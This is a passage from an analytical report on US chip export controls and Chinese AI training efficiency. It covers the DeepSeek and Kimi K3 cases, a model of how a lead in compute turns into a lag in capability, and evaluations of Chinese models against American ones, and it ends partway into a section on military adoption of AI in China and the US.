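The largest saving in the table comes from the mixture of experts, which makes communication between chips harder. It makes sense for a company with too few chips or too little money, but would be an odd choice for one whose only problem was slow links. Google researchers had already trained very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, before the controls. DeepSeek's engineers do blame government restrictions for limiting the number of chips they could use. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over two thousand.

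### The case for scarcity and the replies

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. The Cipher Brief agrees, saying that the companies had "no choice" but to find workarounds and new model designs. This is plausible, since a company that can't buy another ten thousand chips has more reason to spend months on a method that saves 20% of its compute than a company that can. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which uses the internet company Tencent as its main example, argues that better software let Chinese laboratories train strong models on chips as weak as the H20. It also finds that major Chinese companies still got restricted chips, which makes it harder to attribute their efficiency gains to scarcity.

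Amodei replied in January 2025 that V3 was no cheaper than the existing trend predicted. He estimated that training costs normally fall about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so a model of equal quality should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker, by the difference that doubling the compute would make. Together, these estimates mean that V3 could have cost about eight times less than the American models and still have been on trend. V3 cost $5.6 million, so it was not unusually cheap if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million.

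The argument is reasonable but depends heavily on the assumed trend. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same calculation would make V3 only about five to six times cheaper than Sonnet, compared with 11 to 20 times cheaper at tenfold a year. Amodei doesn't give Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two is his rough judgement. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls. Still, Sonnet's cost would have to be well above "a few" tens of millions before V3 looked like a break with the trend.

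The controls may still have had an effect, even though DeepSeek was on trend. DeepSeek might have fallen behind the trend without the extra effort that scarcity demanded, or moved ahead of it with more chips. Amodei believes that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's efficiency, and that the company was not much shorter of resources than American companies. The second claim rests on the unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips and is hard to reconcile with the limit on cluster size that DeepSeek's engineers describe.

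Another advantage, according to RAND, was that DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls, giving it the first cluster of that size in Asia. It therefore developed its methods with far more compute than most start-ups have. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint. Lin and Heim take this as evidence that the controls work, but it doesn't refute the argument that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, since that argument also assumes the company was short of chips. Liang's remark does show that he would have preferred having more chips to being pushed to use fewer.

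Scarcity can also slow the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that researchers need compute to develop and test new ideas, so a chip shortage can reduce how many they try. Lin and Heim add that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls helped China overall, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that they shifted effort from building larger models to building cheaper ones.

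Export controls probably made DeepSeek work harder on communication between chips when it developed V3, and gave it another reason to prefer a design with few active parameters. But the company had shown the same preference in V2, its previous model, and a start-up would have wanted to save money even without the controls.

### What comparison would settle the cause

A convincing test would compare Chinese developers with similar companies that could buy any chip, such as Mistral in France. Researchers would measure how much compute each group needed to reach a given level of performance before and after the controls began in October 2022. If the Chinese group became 12 times as efficient and the other group became nine times as efficient, the controls could explain at most a factor of 12/9, or 1.33, and the rest would be general progress.

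Such a test would be hard to carry out. Few Chinese companies had trained large language models before October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared eight weeks after the first controls and changed developers' plans. Data on compute are also incomplete, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their clusters. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so Mistral can use them. If scarcity did produce a better method in China, both groups would improve, and the comparison would understate the effect.

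The closest quantitative study is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). It tracked how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. It also found that Chinese output of research papers on saving compute grew relative to American output after the 2022 controls.

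Neither result shows that the controls raised training efficiency. The GitHub data don't identify countries, so the team assigned each copy by the hour of the day. Everything up to hour 17 counts as Chinese, which would include most of the working day in Europe and India. For the papers, they calculated

(Chinese papers − American papers) in each quarter − (Chinese papers − American papers) in the third quarter of 2022.

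The gap between Chinese and American counts of efficiency papers can grow even if neither country's priorities change. Suppose each country starts by publishing 100 papers on efficiency. If all Chinese AI research then doubles and all American AI research grows by half, China publishes 200 efficiency papers and the United States 150. The gap has grown from zero to 50, although efficiency still makes up the same share of each country's research. The increases that Jin and colleagues highlight are also mostly in methods for adapting, shrinking or running a finished model. They describe their results as associations and don't claim causation.

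Studies of older controls conflict on whether they increased innovation in China. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied the list of companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. They found that listed Chinese companies spent more on research and applied for more patents between 2017 and 2022 than comparable companies did. Other research on the same list, using an international patent database, found fewer and weaker patents after a company was listed. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites work on controls from 2007 to 2019 that found more high-quality innovation among Chinese technology manufacturers. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in training methods, because developers usually publish those methods or keep them secret.

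### Kimi K3 and the dispute over its chips

The evidence from newer Chinese models is inconclusive. DeepSeek-V4 uses a form of Muon, a training optimizer developed in the United States, where export controls did not limit access to chips. At least that part of the model's efficiency did not originate in a chip shortage in China.

The more disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Within days, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chip, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He also said that Moonshot had used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that the US government opened an investigation. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House,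 according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

Kratsios did not claim to be certain that the chips had trained K3, and he doesn't seem to have published his evidence. The two accusations also differed in law. Before November 2026, American rules already required a licence to supply such chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The rules were less clear about renting time on someone else's chips, which is why BIS wrote the new rule. Thailand is one of five countries to which most shipments of advanced chips now need a licence, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil.

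If Moonshot did train K3 on thousands of GB300s, the model is evidence that chips got past the controls, and it can't show what a developer can achieve without the best ones. If Moonshot used weaker chips, K3 would be a stronger example of efficiency than V3. Outsiders need to know how many chips Moonshot used and what type before they can cite K3 for either side.

### Huawei chips and the November 2026 rule

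Chinese developers can also use domestic chips. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Until recently, most Chinese developers used domestic chips mainly to run finished models and preferred Nvidia's for training.

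Chip supply is a serious limit. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make chips equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Even the higher figure is small for a country with several large AI developers, which need chips to serve customers as well as to train models.

People in the Chinese industry expect the November rule to hurt in the short term. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the mood as worried but not yet depressed. He said the rule and American measures against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" for now. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects significant pressure on the training of large models but thinks the rule will speed up the move to Chinese chips. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology company, sees little effect on businesses that build products with existing models.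 None of the three runs a laboratory that trains leading models, so their views are only indirect evidence of what developers at DeepSeek or Moonshot think.

The size of the new limit suggests that the concern about the largest models is justified. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would total about 32 million units of processing performance, 2.7 times the limit. A developer that rented 750 H100s could still repeat V3's training in about five months, but at the same speed, a run of 1e26 FLOP, which the largest training runs have probably passed, would take more than twelve years.

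Chinese developers therefore have a stronger reason to save compute than they had in 2024. Some of their methods will probably be specific to Huawei's hardware, such as software that works around its slower chips, and of little use to American companies. Others, such as better optimisers or model designs, will work on any chip, and American developers can adopt them as soon as they are published.

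## Does a gain that both sides have help the leader or the follower?

When both countries have a more efficient training method, the follower can match the leader's older models for less money, and the leader can build better models. If the method saves both the same proportion of compute, the leader keeps its lead. The two largest known improvements in language models probably saved a larger proportion for developers with more compute, which favours the leader. Even so, the best Chinese models of 2026 matched American ones from about four to eight months earlier, and the few available estimates suggest they needed much less training compute.

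### Why a shared gain can leave the lead unchanged

The model of Pilz and colleagues, p = f_a(f_h(i)), converts a budget of i dollars into compute (f_h) and the compute into performance (f_a). Merging the two steps gives a single function, f_t(i), which is the performance that i dollars buy in year t. Because chips and algorithms improve, the same budget buys more each year:

f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i).

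The performance effect and the access effect both follow from this inequality. Next year, i dollars will buy a better model than they do now (the performance effect), and the performance they buy now will cost less (the access effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the curve moves up and to the left.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want the same new capability. The large investor can afford it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large investor has a much better model, because the same gains made its own budget go further. Old capabilities can spread quickly in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, though this concerns the cost of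 running a model more than that of training one.

How large the remaining gap looks depends on the scale. In Epoch AI's capability score, k × log(compute) + b, the term b stands for the quality of the method. If both sides use the same method, b cancels out, and the difference between their scores is

k × log(leader's compute / follower's compute).

When both sides get the same efficiency gain, whatever its size, the leader still has the better model, and the follower still needs the same multiple of its own compute to match it. The gap between their prediction errors does narrow, but slowly. A model's error above the lowest achievable level falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute, so a shared gain of g multiplies the gap between the two errors by g^(−α). With the α of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, a threefold gain narrows the gap by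 about 10%.

### A worked example with a tenfold lead

The table shows an invented case in which the leader has ten times the follower's compute and neither buys any more. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the start, and the follower's starting compute is set to 1. The leader's efficiency triples every year, which is close to the best-known estimate for training.

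| Year | Leader | Follower, if it also gains threefold | Ratio | Follower, if it gains only twofold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 270 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 33.8 |

If both sides triple their level each year, a follower that starts at 1 reaches the leader's starting level of 10 after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). By then the leader is at 100, still ten times the follower's level.

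Suppose the follower's efficiency starts at 1 and doubles each year, while the leader's starts at 10 and triples. The follower needs log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3 years, to reach the leader's starting level. After two years the leader is 22.5 times as efficient as the follower, and when the follower reaches 10, the leader is at about 385. A country can therefore reproduce one of its rival's capabilities after another and still fall further behind.

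### What changes the result

The example assumes that more performance is always worth having, which isn't true for some tasks. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader in that field can gain almost nothing from better methods. A voice control system that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands doesn't benefit from a larger vocabulary. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect keeps bringing the follower closer. Steeply diminishing returns work similarly before any ceiling is reached. Hestness and colleagues, in 2017 work cited by Pilz and colleagues, suggested that most AI applications were still far from a technical ceiling, but a particular use can reach a practical one much sooner.

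A leader can also keep its position after losing its performance advantage. It may have used its early profits to reach a larger scale and lower unit costs, or built its models into products that customers find hard to leave. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which put its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A rival with an equally good chatbot then also has to persuade people to change their habits.

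In some contests, the result depends only on who is better. A trading program that reacts slightly faster can take most of the profit, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case. A shared gain doesn't help the follower much in such contests, even if it narrows the absolute gap, because the leader still wins most of the time. The access effect therefore matters more when rival states mainly want to reach a certain capability, but a small lead can matter a great deal when they mainly want to be ahead.

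Budgets also change. Companies increased their investment in AI thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues, and most of the increase came from the largest investors. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Suppose the leader in the example also doubles its compute every year while the follower's stays the same. After two years the ratio is 40, even though both use the same methods. If both double their compute, the ratio stays at 10, but the follower reaches the leader's starting level sooner, in log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years.

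Secret methods help whoever keeps them, and how long they help depends on how they leak. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to publish fewer of their methods and to find new ones first, because they can hire more of the best researchers. Some large companies also design their own chips, which probably cost their own teams less. If the follower gets every method four months late, about as long as Muon took to reach Moonshot, the leader permanently stays an extra four months of progress ahead. At a threefold yearly gain that is a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, so the ratio rises from 10 to about 14 and stays there. The ratio would keep growing, as in the twofold case, only if the leader kept adding secrets that never leak, which seems unlikely over many years. The leading American companies can also combine their own secret methods with China's public ones, though nobody outside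 the companies knows how much this helps.

The model also assumes that developers can use only the AI systems they have trained themselves. Developers without the compute to train a system can still use open-weight models or paid services, though the owners of paid services can cut them off.

### Do larger developers gain more from the same method?

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are the best evidence that the same method can help a large developer more than a small one. The researchers set out to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes they tested on small models, including the transformer, gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total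 to about 76-fold, roughly 1/300 of the earlier estimate.

The missing gains could appear only in larger runs. To test this, the team trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard networks for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. The error above the lowest achievable level fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for the transformers, where C is training compute. Because the transformer's error falls faster, its advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, an early transformer's advantage is about 352-fold.

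The other gain that depended on scale came from a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind found in 2022 that the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate. The OpenAI rule wasted little compute in small runs but more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had followed the first rule and then switched to the second.

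Together these two changes saved a factor of about 1,309, out of a total of 3,360 that the team could reconstruct. Since efficiency gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is by logarithm:

log(1,309) / log(3,360) = 0.88.

The two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains. The original estimate of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times as large as 3,360. The gap could come from better data, many small improvements that the team didn't test, or errors in either estimate.

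By the measured exponents, a switch from LSTMs to transformers improves both developers' models but widens the relative gap in error between them, even if they share the method completely. Suppose one developer has ten times the compute of the other. If both use LSTMs, the smaller developer's error above the minimum is 10^0.067 times the larger one's, or about 17% higher. If both use transformers, it is 10^0.093 times the larger one's, or about 24% higher.

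Most of this effect is extrapolated, which is a serious limitation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took about 2e17 FLOP to train, by the usual formula, while the 2023 estimate is for runs about 65,000 times as large. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves still fit the smallest runs. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at large scale. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gains is more robust than the total, because it held in every variation the team tried.

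The next shared method won't necessarily favour the United States. Chinese developers have used transformers for years, so the past gains no longer separate the two countries. Most of the other changes in the study helped small and large models about equally, and in one Stanford test, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. A future change as large as the transformer might again favour whoever has more compute, but such changes are rare.

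Large developers could also have an advantage in finding these methods. A method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer with few chips might abandon it. Once someone else has shown that it works at scale, the follower can skip the failed experiments, so publication is especially valuable to a follower when a method is expensive to test. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that if large gains depend on growing compute, a limit on compute slows efficiency gains too. A country that couldn't enlarge its training runs would lose some of the benefit of new methods even if it could read about all of them.

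### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators usually measure a lag as the time between a leading model first reaching a score and a newer rival matching it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Chinese companies have made most of the recent leading open-weight models, and counting China's closed models would probably not change the result much. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6.

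*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and in the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier itself. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed by mid-2026.

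CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimates a single ability level for each model from its results on many tests, as examiners do for students who sat different papers. In this method, the probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. V4 Pro came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own choice of tests put the model level with American ones from only two months before.

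The two organisations have opposite interests. A developer benefits from choosing tests that suit its model, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the centre as part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI's figure is still more convincing, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public, which developers can't have trained on. Two months later, CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. It rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

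| Evaluator | Rival model or group | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

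Part of the spread comes from the tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on one set of school mathematics problems of 98.6% for GLM-5.2, 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. All the leading models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can no longer show which is ahead. An average that includes many such tests makes the follower look closer to the leader than it is.

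A short lag can also come with a large difference in ability. CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, but its average gap of eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

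The two measures can disagree like this because a lag measures only how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, using an index of difficult tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model had by then reached 60. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in scores widens immediately, but the lag lengthens only later, if the follower takes a long time to match the jump.

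This makes the results of hacking tests hard to extrapolate. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI says the lag it measured can't be used to predict when open models will match them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer but didn't catch up. CAISI reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2 in July and 57% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the remaining gap, since a copied model may lack the original's hardest skills.

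The lag of four to seven months lets companies with access to the strongest closed models look for weaknesses in their own software before anyone can download a model that finds the same weaknesses. But that is a short time to repair a whole country's systems, and developers can't withdraw open-weight models after release.

### How a short lag fits with a large gap in compute

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China. In the data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in March 2025 and China had about 15%. These shares are only a rough guide to the present balance, because the data covered just 10 to 20% of the world total, both countries have built a great deal since then, and Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad.

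Estimates for individual models suggest an even larger difference. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8e24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6e25, or 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 150, a difference well within the margin of error, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative because OpenAI hasn't published one. Compute is also a poor predictor of scores across developers. xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, by another speculative estimate, but scored slightly lower.

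A tenfold difference in compute sounds as if it should take years to overcome, and in the worked example it took 2.1. But the example held compute constant, while real developers have been increasing it quickly. If G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year and R is its lead in effective compute, then the follower's models match those the leader had

log R / log G

years ago. If compute for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, G is 15. The next table applies this formula to a tenfold lead.

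| Assumed yearly growth | G | Lag behind a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ×3, compute constant | 3 | 25 months |
| Efficiency ×3, compute ×5 | 15 | 10 months |
| Efficiency ×6, compute ×5 | 30 | 8 months |
| Efficiency ×10, compute ×5 | 50 | 7 months |

These are calculations, not measurements, and they assume that both sides have the same methods and that compute grows equally fast in both countries. On these assumptions, a tenfold gap would produce a lag of about seven to ten months, and a fivefold gap with G at 15 would produce a lag of about seven months. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro can therefore be explained without unusual Chinese efficiency or American failure.

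A lag of four months is harder to explain. At G = 15, it corresponds to a lead of only 15^(1/3), or about 2.5-fold. If the leader had ten times the compute, the follower must have been getting about four times as much out of each operation, or the tests must have made the models look more alike than they were. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 raises the same problem. If both compute estimates were right, the compute needed for that score fell about 170-fold a year, nearly three times the 60-fold average in the highest estimate of catch-up progress. Better training methods alone probably don't explain that. Distillation, tuning to well-known tests and an overestimate for GPT-5 could each account for part of it.

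The lag also responds slowly to changes in access to compute. If the leader's compute grows fivefold in a year and the follower's only twofold, perhaps because of export controls, a tenfold lead becomes a 25-fold one. At G = 15, however, the lag increases only from about 10 months to 14. A short lag in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, especially because developers plan training runs long in advance. If the leader's compute stopped growing, the same tenfold lead would gradually turn into a lag of two years, although the follower would be no further behind in compute.

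Developers also use much of the leader's extra compute to run experiments, train smaller models and answer customers' questions, rather than to train the models in these comparisons. A follower with a tenth of the chips can come close on the tests by putting a large share of them into a single training run, but that leaves fewer for everything else. A cheaper model offsets part of this shortage. At advertised prices, AISI's longest hacking runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices include profit margins and sometimes subsidies, so the real difference in compute may be smaller. Even with an efficient model, a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies at once, a disadvantage that one copy's test score doesn't measure.

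## What is more efficient training worth to a state's military and economy?

More efficient training gives a state a capable model sooner and for less money. To benefit from the model, the state also has to adapt it to its own data, find chips to run it on, build it into equipment and offices, and teach people to use it. Efficiency helps with training and adapting the model, partly with finding chips, and hardly at all with the rest. The American and Chinese militaries both get their best models from companies, and most of the delay seems to come after they have the models.

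### From a training run to a working system

Neither the Chinese nor the American military has to train a leading model itself. McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models. A unit of the People's Liberation Army can download many of these models for free. The Pentagon buys access instead. In July 2025 it signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Cheaper training therefore gives both militaries mainly better or cheaper products, and saves little in their own budgets.

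Adapting a model is a form of training, so efficiency gains help with it directly. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries a Reuters investigation from July 2026, describes a paper from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a more ambitious plan. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on intercepted signals, reports from human sources and other intelligence. Such a project would gain little from efficient training without the secret data and staff with clearance to prepare it.

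Training a model more efficiently does not by itself reduce the number of chips needed to run it. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to use with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 32 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy of that model needs two, and sixteen can hold at most eight copies, which is enough for a research group but not for an army.

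Efficiency helps when it lets a small model do the work of a large one. *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, Головне в Україні's account of the Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then navigate and help select targets without a radio link.

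Integrating AI and training people to use it take staff and time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one American official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let the official build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the model to an inbox. More efficient AI training would not have removed either restriction.

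The Pentagon has had some success when it sent specialists to work alongside users. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the head of a Pentagon task force said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, though he was describing his own team's work. Such specialists are also scarce. *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong* summarises an April 2026 study by Congress's audit office, in which every agency, including the Pentagon, said that access to experts was a problem when buying AI.

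### What the Chinese military has asked for

Most public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from procurement notices, which show what a unit wanted to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The table lists some notices that name a commercial model or an American chip. The later notices come from a report by two House committees, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

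| Date | What the PLA asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours of supercomputer time, with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips available | McFaul and Bresnick |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training ground for cyber operations that works with DeepSeek, including for "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |
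| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that can run Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access | IANS |

The committees also cite a 10 July notice for a cyber training ground. Its wording is nearly the same as that of the March 2025 notice, so the two may concern the same project. The committees do not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

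Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of DeepSeek notices in six months, a tiny share of the total. The platform they appeared on posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). Secret projects may never appear on a public platform, so the notices could also understate the PLA's interest.

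Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests, though an award doesn't prove delivery either. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. The evidence of actual use is mainly claims. Recorded Future (2025) reports that a defence contractor says it has supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. A senior designer of Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report some military pilot projects but call adoption "nascent".

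PLA researchers value DeepSeek partly for its efficiency, because they believe it lets advanced reasoning run on weaker Chinese chips. One paper puts DeepSeek's energy use in training about 40% below that of models like GPT-4, but this figure should be treated with caution because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training details. Artillery academy experts reportedly consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. Other researchers worry about unstable outputs, including overly aggressive choices of targets.

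### American contracts and deployment

American sources document actual military use much better. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US networks. The US military later used Anthropic's models in the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

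The Pentagon then changed suppliers. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 1 May it announced deals with seven other companies for its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Later that month an appeals court upheld one of the government's two designations of Anthropic; a California court had already rejected the other (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

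If Michael's figure is right, the Pentagon replaced a main supplier in about half a year. That would mean leading models are fairly interchangeable for much military work, and a lead of a few months is worth little in those tasks. But Michael had reason to make the change sound easy.

The Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil in December 2025 for unclassified work by more than 3 million staff. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and by late September more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Adoption is wide, but user counts don't distinguish minor uses, such as drafting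 one letter, from major ones, such as reorganising a supply depot.

More independent systems are still being tested. The Army has trained AI agents for cyber defence in an isolated test environment and let them work under human supervision on its part of the military network. The commander in charge said in October 2026 that it was an open question whether people were ready to let an agent take action, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

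### The argument that a short lead could be decisive

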